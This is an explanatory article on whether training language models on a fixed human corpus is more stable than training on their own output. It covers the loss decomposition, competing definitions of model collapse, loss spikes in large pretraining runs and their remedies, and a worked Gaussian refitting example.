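# Is pretraining on internet text more stable than training on a model's own output?

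## What the claim says and what "stable" means

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of its training. Developers run the model over a very large collection of text, mostly from the web, and adjust its internal numbers (the parameters) until it assigns high probability to the tokens that people wrote. The collection is a fixed corpus if its content does not depend on the model that learns from it.

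Developers can train a model or its successor on text the model wrote, which is called self-generated data. If every round of training uses only text written by the previous round's model, the process is a closed loop. Research since 2023 has found several ways closed loops go wrong, which are usually grouped under the name model collapse. Many people in the field draw the broad lesson that a model learns stably from a large, fixed body of human writing, but drifts, loses variety or breaks down when it learns from its own output.

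Part of that lesson is a mathematical identity. The rest depends on the corpus and on what "stable" means, and people use the word in different ways.

### The loss on a fixed corpus

At each position in a text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it is 0.69 for a token given 50% and 4.6 for a token given 1%. An optimiser then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and moves on to the next batch of text. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) explain in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that, over many batches, this brings the model's probabilities closer to the frequencies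 in its training data.

Write P for the distribution of continuations in the corpus and Q for the model's. The average loss then splits exactly in two:

expected loss = H(P) + KL(P ‖ Q)

The entropy of the corpus, H(P) = −Σ P(x) ln P(x), measures how unpredictable its text remains even to a reader who knows every frequency in it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from corpus to model, KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)], is never negative and is zero only when the model matches the corpus exactly. The split follows from writing −ln Q(x) as −ln P(x) + ln [P(x)/Q(x)] and averaging over the corpus.

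*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) attributes the entropy term to the many possible choices human writers have for the next word. The term contains no model parameters. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the entropy therefore has no effect on the gradient (the direction of the update), so lowering the loss is the same as lowering the divergence. On average, then, every update moves the model towards P, which stays fixed.

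A small example shows the pull. Suppose that after some phrase the corpus continues with one word 90% of the time, with a second word 9% of the time and with a third 1% of the time, while the model gives them 95%, 4.5% and 0.5%. The entropy of the corpus at this point is 0.358 nats (a nat is the unit that natural logarithms give, about 1.44 bits). The model's expected loss is 0.378 nats. The gap between the two is the divergence:

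0.90 ln(0.90/0.95) + 0.09 ln(0.09/0.045) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.005) = −0.0487 + 0.0624 + 0.0069 ≈ 0.021 nats

Training can remove at most those 0.021 nats. If it could adjust the three scores directly, the expected change in each would be proportional to the word's corpus frequency minus the model's probability for it, which is −0.05 for the common word, +0.045 for the second and +0.005 for the rare one. The expected changes reach zero when the model reaches 90/9/1, and if it overshoots, they reverse sign and move it back. Text sampled from the model itself would contain the words in the proportions 95/4.5/0.5 on average, so the expected change in each score would be zero.

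Nobody can calculate the floor for real models, so researchers extrapolate it from the losses of existing models. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses a working value of 0.593 bits per byte of text, for models that see 512 bytes of context. Under the same settings, Kimi-K2-Base, a pretrained model from the company Moonshot AI, reaches 0.638, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base reaches 0.682. By that estimate, about 7% of Kimi's loss and 13% of DeepSeek's is reducible. The estimate is uncertain, since the same study also tries a floor as high as Kimi's own loss, which would leave Kimi no room to improve. The floor also depends on how much context the model sees, because conditioning on more text never increases entropy, as *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) points out. Larger models and more data shrink the reducible part of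 the loss but don't change the floor, according to *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026). This reading of the loss goes back at least to *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), which interpreted its measured trends as the intrinsic entropy of the data plus a divergence that would go to zero with unlimited data, model size and computation.

The identity describes the average update, so it gives no guarantee about a particular batch or a step that is too large. It also applies whatever P contains. A corpus of spam has an entropy too, and a model trained on it will move towards the corpus's distribution just as dependably.

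### From the identity to the claim

The full argument for fixed human text adds some premises to the identity. It goes roughly like this:

1. A fixed corpus gives training a target that stays put, so later batches can correct a mistake that earlier batches caused.
2. Human writing has high entropy, with a long tail of rare words, facts and styles, and a model that moves towards it has to take on that variety.
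3. Text from a model contains the model's mistakes, and a finite sample of it will miss some of what is rare.
4. A successor that learns only from such text has those mistakes and gaps in its target, where no amount of further training on the same text will remove them.
5. Repeating this, with nothing from outside to correct it, carries the models away from human text.

Huang and colleagues come close to formalizing the contrast when they classify training methods by whether the target distribution depends on the current model. Pretraining has a fixed target, and so does distillation, in which a student model imitates a teacher. In reinforcement learning, where a model tries out answers and is trained towards the ones that score well, the target is the model's own distribution over its successful answers. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, an ideal update would raise the share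 of right answers without changing that target. In real training the target drifts, partly because random noise in the updates accumulates.

Their classification implies that who wrote the training text and where the target comes from are separate matters, which the popular version of the claim tends to miss. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, but the target is still fixed because a fixed teacher supplies the probabilities the student should have assigned. The identity concerns only the target. A fixed target also doesn't guarantee smooth learning. Huang and colleagues prove that when student and teacher are far apart, the gradient estimates in on-policy distillation can, under specific conditions, be noisier than those from ordinary imitation of the teacher's text by an arbitrarily large factor.

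Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, gave an informal version of the argument in October 2025 in his interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said people gain knowledge from a book by working through the thoughts it prompts. A model could in principle do the same by writing reflections on a chapter and then training on them. Karpathy expects that doing this for long would make the model worse because its samples are "silently collapsed", meaning that each one looks fine but ten of them are much the same. He suggests testing this by asking ChatGPT for jokes, since it seems to have about three.

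A choice among three equally likely jokes has an entropy of 1.1 nats (the natural logarithm of 3), and a choice among a thousand has 6.9. "Silently" here means that you can't tell the difference by reading a single joke. Karpathy said that people are noisier and keep a great deal of entropy in what they write.

He hedged the argument more than those who repeat it usually do. At first he said there was "possibly no fundamental solution". About five minutes later, when Patel asked why the problem was so fundamental, he said that he did not know whether it was "super fundamental" and that he had not done the experiments. He thought one could probably train a model to keep its entropy higher, but that it might then start using extremely rare words or a language of its own. He also suggested a more mundane cause, that the labs have not tried very hard to preserve diversity because most uses of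 these models do not need it.

That last remark weakens the joke test as evidence about self-training in general. After pretraining, ChatGPT was trained further to make it a useful assistant, and that training may account for much of the narrowness. If so, the collapse in its samples is partly due to what developers chose to optimise, and a model fresh from pretraining might produce a much wider range. Karpathy's point about repeated training on a model's own samples could still hold, but the joke test does not establish it.

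### The same argument in reinforcement learning

Researchers who train agents to act, such as simulated robots, reached a similar view. Such an agent usually gathers its own data. It acts, observes what happens, updates its policy (its rule for choosing actions) and acts again. Each update changes what it will see next, so the training data are non-stationary. Brandfonbrener's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *Bridging the Gap from Supervised Learning to Control*, contrasts this with supervised learning, where people curate a fixed dataset. He credits much of the success of supervised learning to good datasets and to simple algorithms that scale easily. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent also learns only from a fixed dataset, in this case of interactions collected beforehand, which removes both the non-stationary data and the need to explore.

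The dissertation also shows that a fixed dataset does not always make training stable. Many offline algorithms estimate how much reward an action will eventually bring, and they build the training target for that estimate partly from their own current estimates, so the target moves even though the data does not. The policy also drifts away from the one that collected the data. The algorithm then has to estimate the value of actions for which it has little evidence, and the policy comes to favor actions whose value is overestimated. Brandfonbrener found that a simpler method, which evaluates the original policy once and improves on it once, often did better than methods that repeat these steps. On one benchmark task, a simulated hopping robot with medium-quality data, it scored 83.3, against 58.8 for the best of the repeated methods. The repeated methods kept a clear advantage when the data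 came from random actions.

For language models, the parallel supports only a restricted form of the claim. Pretraining fixes both the data and the target, and the guarantee does not apply to a method that fixes only the data.

### Three senses of stability

Engineers usually call a training run stable if it does not diverge. The loss goes down, perhaps with occasional loss spikes (sudden rises), and the run finishes without needing a restart. The identity helps only a little here because it gives the direction of the average update but leaves out step size, numerical precision and network architecture, which can make a run diverge even on good human text.

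Research on model collapse examines whether models stay close to human text over a longer process, in which each generation contributes to the training of the next. The case for a fixed human corpus is strongest here. If the fifth model in a series trains on the same human corpus as the first, the mistakes of the previous four can't enter its training data.

Users care instead about whether a finished model's behaviour drifts while they are using it. In pretraining, the model always predicts the next token after a passage that a person wrote, because the loss, as Huang and colleagues formulate it, uses "ground-truth prefixes". In use, the model continues its own text. A mistake can lead it into text unlike anything in the corpus, where its next prediction is less reliable. If each token had an independent 1% chance of such a mistake, for example, about 63% of 100-token answers would contain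 at least one. Loss on the corpus does not measure how well the model recovers from these mistakes.

A system can be stable in one of these three senses but not in the others. A closed loop may produce smooth loss curves while its models' output becomes less like human writing. The loss may even be lower, because the lowest achievable loss is the entropy of the training text, and text that has lost its variety is easier to predict. Tests on held-out data can also be slow to reveal the problem. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) reports recursive training runs in which standard validation metrics at first stayed stable while the entropy of the models' predictions was already falling.

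### Eight definitions of model collapse

Even within research on successive generations, authors do not agree on what counts as failure. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, annotated 28 publications by hand and found eight definitions of model collapse. Many publications gave no explicit definition, and some used several without saying so. The definitions fall into three families, which concern the loss on real data, the shape of the distribution, and the value of additional data. "Population risk" in the table is the expected loss over the whole distribution of real data, which for a language model is its average loss on human text.

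| Family | A model collapses when ... |
|---|---|
| Loss on real data | population risk rises rapidly and critically ("catastrophic" often has no stated threshold) |
| Loss on real data | population risk is at all higher than with real data alone |
| Loss on real data | population risk grows without bound over the generations |
| Shape of the distribution | variance or diversity shrinks towards zero |
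| Shape of the distribution | whole modes (clusters of similar data) vanish or blur into one another |
| Shape of the distribution | the tail of rare data disappears |
| Shape of the distribution | output appears that the real distribution does not contain |
| Value of more data | performance no longer improves with dataset size as it did on real data |

The choice of definition can reverse the conclusion. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a dispute over an image generator that Alemohammad and colleagues trained partly on synthetic images. Its error score doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues saw a collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues looked at the same figure and concluded that the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

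Average loss is also a poor measure of how well a model preserves the tail. Take the earlier corpus with its 90/9/1 split, and a second model that gives 90%, 9.9% and 0.1%. This model produces the rarest word only a tenth as often as people do. Yet its divergence from the corpus is about 0.014 nats, smaller than the 0.021 of the model that halved the frequency of the two rarer words. The second model therefore ranks better by population risk, even though it has degraded more under the definition that concerns the tail.

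### What the argument assumes

The case for pretraining on a fixed corpus relies on five properties of that corpus, all of them open to testing.

- People wrote it. The high entropy that Karpathy values belongs to human text, and the argument lends it to "internet text" on the understanding that the two are the same. He does not defend the quality of the material, by the way: in the same interview he described a random document from a pretraining set as garbage.

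- It does not depend on the model. This fails most obviously in a closed loop. It also fails, more gradually, if models publish text on the web and developers then collect the web again. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) notes that the training distribution may drift from the true one when models train repeatedly on their own output or on that of other models.

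- It covers the tail. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) treats language as a collection of patterns whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, with a few very common ones and a great many rare ones, and describes scaling as pushing a frontier of coverage deeper into the rare ones. A filter that removes unusual documents cuts off part of that territory before training starts, even if every remaining word is human.

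- It has many independent authors. Where writers err in different directions, their errors partly cancel, and the random error in a measured frequency shrinks with the square root of their number. A million documents from a single model share the same leanings, so adding another million does not average them out. Human authors who copy one another raise a milder form of the same difficulty.

- It is large enough. The target in training is a finite sample of human writing, and a small sample has holes. A corpus of 100,000 words has about a 90% chance of containing no instance of a word that occurs once in a million. Llama 3, a model from Meta, trained on 15 trillion tokens according to Schaeffer and colleagues, and at that size the same word would turn up some 15 million times. Size helps only so far as the new text is really new, however. Zenil and colleagues observe that a large body of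 nominally real data can do little to correct a model if it repeats what the model already represents, while a proof checker or a failed experiment can correct it without adding any human text.

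## Loss spikes in large pretraining runs

Large runs on fixed text are often unstable in the engineers' sense. The loss jumps, sometimes within a single step, and then either falls back by itself or stays high until somebody intervenes. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), which describes the 300-billion-parameter model Ling, distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide spikes, which last longer and can push benchmark results close to random guessing. It reports that spikes were difficult to eliminate completely.

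### OPT and PaLM

Zhang, Roller and colleagues at Meta (2022) trained OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters, on a corpus of roughly 180 billion tokens. In *OPT*, they report at least 35 manual restarts over two months and estimate more than 70 automatic ones, but these followed hardware failures. They don't say how many times the loss diverged.

When the run diverged, the team went back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the training state), lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and resumed training. Divergences tended to coincide with growing activations in the model's last layer and a collapse of the "loss scalar", a multiplier that keeps very small gradients from rounding to zero in 16-bit arithmetic. The team therefore restarted from points where the scalar had not collapsed and the activations would shrink afterwards. Early in the run, they also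 lowered the gradient clipping limit, the length above which gradients are shortened, from 1.0 to 0.3. They tried switching to a simpler optimiser, but this failed because learning soon stalled.

They had also left parts of the Pile, a public text collection, out of the training data, partly because those parts tended to cause gradient spikes in a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

The loss also spiked during training of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, roughly 20 times according to *COPUS* (2026), a paper on choosing batch sizes. Engineers recovered by returning to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipping the batch that had triggered it.

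Skipping the batch doesn't show what caused the spike, because it would help in either of two cases. The batch may have been bad enough to cause a spike in any model, or it may have been ordinary text that caused one only because of the model's state at the time. Training on the same text with the model in a different state would help tell these apart.

### The same text in a different state

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the openly documented OLMo 2 models, describes finding many documents with long repetitions of the same few tokens in batches where the loss spiked. But a sequence that caused a spike in a large model might not cause one in a smaller model trained on the same data, or after the data was reshuffled. The same sequences also appeared in batches without spikes.

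*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six models. The team counted a spike whenever a step's loss exceeded the recent median by more than five times the run's typical fluctuation. It included spikes on branches it later discarded by returning to a checkpoint. A rollback here means a return of more than 250 steps.

| Model | Spikes in the final run | Spikes on discarded branches | Rollbacks |
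|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 65 | 2 | 3 |
| 3.7B | 225 | 1 | 1 |
| 7B | 403 | 106 | 43 |
| 32B | 100 | 5 | 13 |
| 36B | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 83 | 184 | 29 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 71 | 38 | 11 |

The 3.7B and 36B models trained on the same batches at every step, with the same batch size, peak learning rate and weight decay (a small, steady shrinking of the parameters). Yet the smaller model's final run had 225 spikes and the larger one's had 30. The models differ in architecture as well as size, since the 36B model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The 7B and 32B models also shared their batches and had 403 and 100 spikes, although the 7B model had twice the learning rate. These ratios are rough because a spike count depends partly on how noisy each run normally is. Still, if certain batches caused spikes regardless of the model,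 the paired models should have had much more similar counts.

The 375B run came close to a direct test. Near step 199,555, its loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, above the 12.4 of a model that gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability. Engineers resumed the run from step 199,500, and it spiked again. Of ten resumes, six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps. The engineers then went back to step 196,000, and the run passed the same point without a spike.

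Spikes that return at almost the same step suggest that the same batches were triggering them. The team does not state outright that the data came in the same order after the deeper rollback. If it did, the model got past the same text because 3,500 steps of retraining had left its parameters or optimiser in a slightly different state. Spikes returned a few hundred steps later, and the team resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before another rollback got the run past that stretch.

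Smaller experiments also show that removing data is not enough. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), skipping the batches that triggered spikes and restoring the optimiser's earlier state only delayed further spikes. Masking the highest-loss tokens, as few as 0.2% of the total, suppressed the visible spikes, but the model then learned less well. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports that spikes in training a chemistry model could not be traced to particular data and came back under several different shuffles.

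The Ling developers attribute loss spikes to specific interactions between the data and the optimiser state. They therefore skip the affected update and mix its data into later batches at random. Reusing the data would make little sense if the text itself were defective.

### How training goes wrong

Researchers have identified several ways in which a model and its optimiser can become vulnerable to instability. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) reproduced two of them by training small models at high learning rates. Both problems cause slow divergence rather than sudden spikes, but developers of large models still guard against them.

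**Attention logits grow too large.** In an attention layer, each token has a query vector and a key vector, both with d entries. The attention logit is the dot product of a token's query and the key of a token it can attend to, divided by √d. A softmax turns the logits into attention weights. If training doubles the length of both queries and keys, every logit becomes four times as large. In a two-way softmax, logits that were 2 apart, with weights of 88% and 12%, are then 8 apart, with weights of 99.97% and 0.03%. The softmax's sensitivity is p(1 − p), where p is either weight. It falls from 0.105 to about 0.0003, so the layer can hardly learn to attend to anything else.

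In experiments by Wortsman and colleagues, every model whose largest attention logit exceeded about 10,000 diverged. They fitted a curve to the logits of smaller models and predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would exceed that threshold at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained one at that rate, it diverged. They also forced large logits on a model with 10 million parameters. Its loss got worse when the logits reached around 1,000, and by 10,000 it did worse than a version with no attention or feed-forward layers.

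The remedy is query-key normalisation, or QK-norm, which rescales every query and key to a standard length before the dot product. If that length is √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector, the logit can be at most √d · √d / √d = √d, which is 11.3 when d is 128. A learned scaling factor can raise this limit. With QK-norm, Wortsman and colleagues could train a 1.2-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.3.

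**Output logits drift.** The model's final scores, or logits, also pass through a softmax, whose output depends only on the differences between them. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as −98, −99 and −100. The ordinary loss is therefore the same in both cases, so it doesn't stop all the scores from drifting down together. Drift this large matters because computers store large numbers less precisely. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values near 98 are half a unit apart, so the format can lose small differences between scores.

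Wortsman and colleagues saw this drift towards the end of training, in models without weight decay. The usual remedy, z-loss, adds a penalty of 0.0001 · (log Z)², where Z is the sum of the exponentials of the scores. For the scores 2, 1 and 0, the penalty is a negligible 0.0006 or so. For −98, −99 and −100, it is 0.95, which is more than the 375B model's ordinary loss late in training.

**The optimiser's statistics become outdated.** Most of these runs use the AdamW optimiser. For each parameter, it keeps running averages of the gradient (v) and the squared gradient (u), and makes an update proportional to v / (√u + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This keeps updates at a similar size whether gradients are large or small, as long as u is up to date. The setting β₂ determines how much weight the old u keeps at each step.

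Suppose a parameter's gradient has long been 1, then jumps to 10 and stays there, and β₁, the decay rate for v, has its usual value of 0.9. Ten steps after the jump, v is 6.9. If β₂ is 0.999, √u is only 1.4, and the update is almost five times its normal size. If β₂ is 0.95, √u is 6.4, and the update is only about 8% larger than normal.

*COPUS* attributes some of its spikes to this kind of lag. They appeared when the researchers increased the batch size and learning rate together, while u still reflected the earlier gradients. The chemistry researchers stopped their spikes by lowering β₂ and moving the normalisation earlier in each layer. But stale statistics can't be the whole explanation, because OPT-175B and the K2-Horizon models used a β₂ of 0.95 and still spiked.

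**The step is too large for the curvature.** Near the bottom of a valley with curvature λ, the loss is roughly λx²/2, where x is the distance from the bottom. A gradient step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is greater than 2, each step overshoots the bottom and lands farther away on the other side, so the loss rises.

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives an example with two parameters, whose loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2. Any pair whose product is 1 has zero loss, and these pairs form a valley with curvature w₁² + w₂². At a learning rate of 0.95, steps are stable only where the curvature is below 2/0.95 = 2.11. When training starts in a steeper part of the valley, the loss rises tenfold within two steps, and the parameters then settle where the curvature is 2.01. This spike occurs even though the example has no data and its target is fixed.

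Wortsman and colleagues explain in their review of earlier work that curvature also tends to increase during training until it reaches the limit. For AdamW, the limit applies after the optimiser has rescaled the gradients. When β₂ is high, the rescaling adapts slowly, and the loss spikes while the model moves to a region of lower curvature. Lowering β₂ removes the spikes because the rescaling then adapts in time. This may be another description of the effect of stale statistics. It is still not known whether spikes in the largest runs arise in this way.

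### What developers changed, and how well it worked

The OLMo developers had a practical reason to study all this, since spikes became more frequent as their models grew and threatened to make larger runs impossible. They define a spike score as the percentage of values at least seven standard deviations away from the average of the last 1,000. They tested their changes mostly one at a time:

- They started all parameters from the same random distribution instead of giving later layers smaller values. In a test run set up to spike quickly, the spike score of the gradient norm (the gradient's overall length) fell from 0.40 to 0.03.
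- They added QK-norm and normalised the outputs of each block instead of its inputs. Neither change helped by itself, but together they lowered the score from 0.108 to 0.069.
- They stopped applying weight decay to the token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input), because very small embeddings can produce large gradients. The run with decay scored 0.16 and the one without it 0.092.
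- They removed every document in which a sequence of up to 13 tokens repeats 32 times or more, and the training code ignores any such passages that remain. This eliminated many gradient spikes but not all of them, and the gradient norm still grew slowly over the run.

The final OLMo 2 curves are much smoother than the previous version's. But the developers changed the training data between versions, so the separate tests are better evidence than the overall comparison.

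The developers also ran tests in which they changed only the learning rate. At ten times the original rate, the loss spiked several times during warmup and did not fully recover. At two, three and four times the original, training went normally. After the developers lowered the rate to zero at the end, all the runs that had not failed reached practically the same training loss. So the learning rate alone can determine whether training on the same corpus fails or goes smoothly, but a fairly wide range of rates gives nearly the same result.

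Some findings conflict. *The Role of Quantization* compares five matched pairs of runs and attributes a large reduction in spikes to learnable scaling factors in the normalisation layers. The OLMo developers saw no difference when they switched from a normalisation without such factors to RMSNorm, the type the other study used. They also observed that spikes in the gradient norm often came before spikes in the loss. The K2 Team, however, found a useful signal only in the last ten steps before a spike, and those steps may already be part of it.

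Newer and larger models need further precautions. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports notable instability in training two mixture-of-experts models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Rollbacks helped only until the loss spikes returned. The paper traces the spikes to extreme values in the expert layers, which the routing of tokens to experts seemed to make worse.

The developers responded with a technique they call Anticipatory Routing. The model computes its features with current parameters but uses parameters from some steps earlier to choose experts, so a disturbance in the network does not immediately alter the routing. This adds about 20% to training time while it is active, so the system switches it on only after a spike and a short rollback, and later switches it off. The developers also keep certain values inside the feed-forward layers between −10 and 10.

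A third safeguard keeps signals from growing as they pass between layers. DeepSeek-V4 has several parallel channels between its layers and mixes them with a matrix at each layer. The developers force the matrix to have non-negative entries, with rows and columns that add up to one, so that mixing can't amplify the signal. Without this constraint, an increase of only 10% per layer would compound to a factor of about 335 over the larger model's 61 layers. The developers publish no count of spikes, but they say that Anticipatory Routing and the limits on values kept training stable without harming performance. They also say they don't fully understand why these two methods work.

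The K2 Team did publish counts, which show that spikes are still common in 2026 and that their timing varies with the learning-rate schedule. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that the great majority of the team's previous model's spikes fell in the first 40% of training, while the learning rate was falling along a cosine curve. The 0.9B model in K2-Horizon had the same kind of schedule, and 91% of its spikes came in the first 40%. The other models kept their peak learning rate throughout pretraining. The 7B model had 43% of its spikes in the first 40%, close to an even spread, and the team suspects that this is because the learning rate was constant. In the later training of the 375B model, the team lowered the rate to a tenth of its peak during the first and longest stage, then held it there, and needed only three rollbacks.

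### What the fixed corpus contributes

A published loss curve can leave out many of a run's spikes. In the first phase of the 375B run, 69% of the spikes happened on branches that the team discarded, so they do not appear in the final model's history. In one of them, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The team went back about 2,500 steps, and the second attempt passed the same stretch without trouble.

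A fixed corpus makes this kind of repair fairly simple. The failed branch added nothing to the training text, so after a rollback the target is the same as if the spike had never happened. The team doesn't have to clean up the data, but it does lose computing time, sometimes a lot. The deepest rollback of the 7B model discarded 22,124 steps, or about 440 billion tokens of training. The repair also works for the roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens prepared for these models, because it depends on the text staying the same, not on who wrote it.

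## A Gaussian refitted to its own samples

In a closed loop, the training data change every round, and nothing in the loop preserves the original. The simplest example needs no neural network. It uses a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve, which has two parameters: a mean, which sets its centre, and a variance, which sets its width. (The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.) The loop runs as follows:

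1. Draw n real samples from a Gaussian with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀².
2. Fit a new Gaussian. Its mean is the average of the samples, and its variance is the sum of their squared distances from that average, divided by n − 1.
3. Draw n new samples from the fitted Gaussian, discard the old ones and return to step 2.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n is a standard correction that makes the estimated variance right on average.

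### Why nothing pulls the model back

Fitting a model means raising the log-likelihood, which is the negative of the total loss. For a Gaussian with mean m and variance s², a sample x contributes (x − m)/s² to the gradient for m. If x comes from the real distribution, that contribution averages (μ₀ − m)/s², which moves m back towards μ₀. If x comes from the model, x averages m, so the contribution averages zero, as in the earlier example with three words.

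The same is true of every parameter θ of any model whose probabilities p(x) vary smoothly with θ:

average gradient = Σ p(x) · ∂ ln p(x)/∂θ = Σ ∂p(x)/∂θ = ∂(Σ p(x))/∂θ = ∂(1)/∂θ = 0

The probabilities add up to one whatever θ is, so their sum can't change.

The parameters drift even though their average change is zero. Any 100 samples have an average slightly above or below m, and the refit moves the mean there. The next samples centre on the new mean and contain no information about the old one. A martingale is a process whose expected next value always equals its current value. Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, show that plain refitting produces martingales throughout the exponential families, a large class of models that includes Gaussians and simple tables of word frequencies. When the quantities are bounded, as word frequencies are, the process ends up in a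 state it can't leave.

The argument assumes that the samples come from the model's unaltered distribution. If developers sample in a way that favours likely outputs, the average gradient is no longer zero and narrows the model further.

### The loop with 100 samples

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, write one round of the loop as

new mean = old mean + a random step with variance σ²/n

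new variance = σ² · χ²/(n − 1)

where σ² is the old variance and χ² is the sum of n − 1 squared draws from a standard Gaussian. With n = 100, the factor χ²/99 averages exactly 1 and has a standard deviation of √(2/99) = 0.142. In a typical round, then, the variance rises or falls by something like 14%.

These changes multiply, so a rise and an equal percentage fall do not cancel. A 14.2% rise followed by a 14.2% fall leaves 1.142 × 0.858 = 0.980 of the variance, a loss of 2% over two rounds. More exactly, the logarithm of the factor by which the variance changes each round averages −0.0101. The variance of a typical run therefore shrinks by about 1% a round and halves in about 69 rounds.

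The mean takes a random step each round. The steps are as likely to go up as down, so their squared sizes add up on average. The variance also keeps its original average, σ₀², across all possible runs, which gives

average squared error of the mean after t rounds = t · σ₀²/n

After 100 rounds with 100 samples each, counting the first fit to real data, the average squared error equals the original variance.

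If each round is instead fitted to 100 fresh real samples, the squared error averages σ₀²/100 in every round, from the first to the hundredth, because each fit starts again from the real distribution. Pooling all 10,000 samples would reduce it to σ₀²/10,000. A fixed corpus corresponds to using the same 100 real samples in every round. The fit is then identical each time, so its error stays the same, and whatever was unrepresentative about those samples stays in the model.

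### Rare runs and typical runs

The formula t · σ₀²/n grows without limit, yet a typical run comes to rest. Its steps depend on its current variance, and as the variance shrinks, so do the steps. If the variance fell by exactly 1% every round, the variances of all the steps would add up to

(σ₀²/100) · (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = σ₀²

Such a run ends with a distribution of almost no width, typically centered within about one original standard deviation of the true mean but not at it. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that, with probability one, a run's mean and variance converge to finite limits, which differ from run to run.

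Rare runs account for the growing average. By round 500, the variance of a typical run is below 1% of the original, so a few runs must have enormous variances to keep the average at σ₀². In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Xu, He and Cheng (2025) simulated 10,000 runs of a slightly simpler loop, in which the mean is known and only the variance, initially 1, is refitted to 100 samples. After 500 rounds, the variance was below 0.05 in more than 70% of the runs, but the largest exceeded 10,000. The squared error of the variance, averaged over all the runs, exceeded 12,000. A single run produced most of that average, since a variance of 10,000 contributes about 10,000²/10,000 = 10,000 to it. The exact average is (1 + 2/n)⁵⁰⁰ − 1, or about 20,000, so even 10,000 runs were too few to measure it well.

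For this reason, Xu and colleagues prefer to define collapse by what probably happens in one run. They argue that developers train one series of language models and never see the average over thousands of alternative series. The average is also sensitive to a small detail of the fit. If step 2 divides by n instead of n − 1, the average variance falls by 1% every round, and the average squared error of the mean levels off at σ₀² instead of growing without limit. The typical run then loses its variance twice as fast, but the loop no longer counts as collapsed under the definition based on unbounded error.

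Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the wandering mean, not the shrinking variance, makes the average distance from the original distribution diverge. In one dimension, the squared distance they use is (μ − μ₀)² + (σ − σ₀)². The second term averages at most 2σ₀², so the unbounded growth comes entirely from the first.

How quickly all this happens depends on n. Suresh and colleagues prove that

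probability that σ exceeds ε after k rounds ≤ (σ₀/ε) · e^(−k/(4n − 1))

For n = 100, this guarantees that after 2,114 rounds the standard deviation will be below a tenth of its original value in at least 95% of runs. A typical run takes only about 450 rounds to get there. Both figures grow in proportion to n. With a million samples a round, the variance would take almost 700,000 rounds to halve. If a model deteriorates within a few rounds, sampling error in a well-measured quantity can't be the cause, so the deterioration must come from rare patterns or from errors of another kind.

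### How a rare word disappears

A table of word frequencies can go through the same loop. Suppose a word makes up 1% of human text, and each round draws 100 words. The chance that the word is missing from the first sample is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it is missing, plain refitting sets its probability to zero, and no later sample can contain it.

In the other 63% of loops, the word's frequency has risen to 1.6% on average, so the average over all loops is still the correct 1%. It stays at 1% in later rounds, even as more loops lose the word. According to the formula of Suresh and colleagues, about 84% of loops have lost the word after ten rounds. Its frequency in the remaining loops averages about 6%.

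They also show that a word with λ occurrences in the original data survives k rounds with probability at least 1 − e^(−λ/k). A word with 1,000 occurrences is almost certain to survive 100 rounds, but for a word with one occurrence the lower bound is only about 1%. Rare words therefore disappear first, while common words hardly change.

Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) show in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* that the loop eventually leaves only one word, and that each word's chance of being the one left equals its original frequency. The rare word is therefore the only one left in 1% of loops. They also calculate that the probability that two random draws are different words falls on average by a fraction of exactly 1/n each round, where n is the number of draws per round. With 100 draws, it halves in 69 rounds, like the variance of the Gaussian.

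Seddik and colleagues treat each context in a language model as a separate loop, so n is the number of times that context occurs in the training data. A phrase that occurs 100 times has an n of 100 even in a corpus of trillions of tokens. A huge corpus may therefore preserve variety in what follows common phrases for a very long time and still lose it in what follows uncommon ones.

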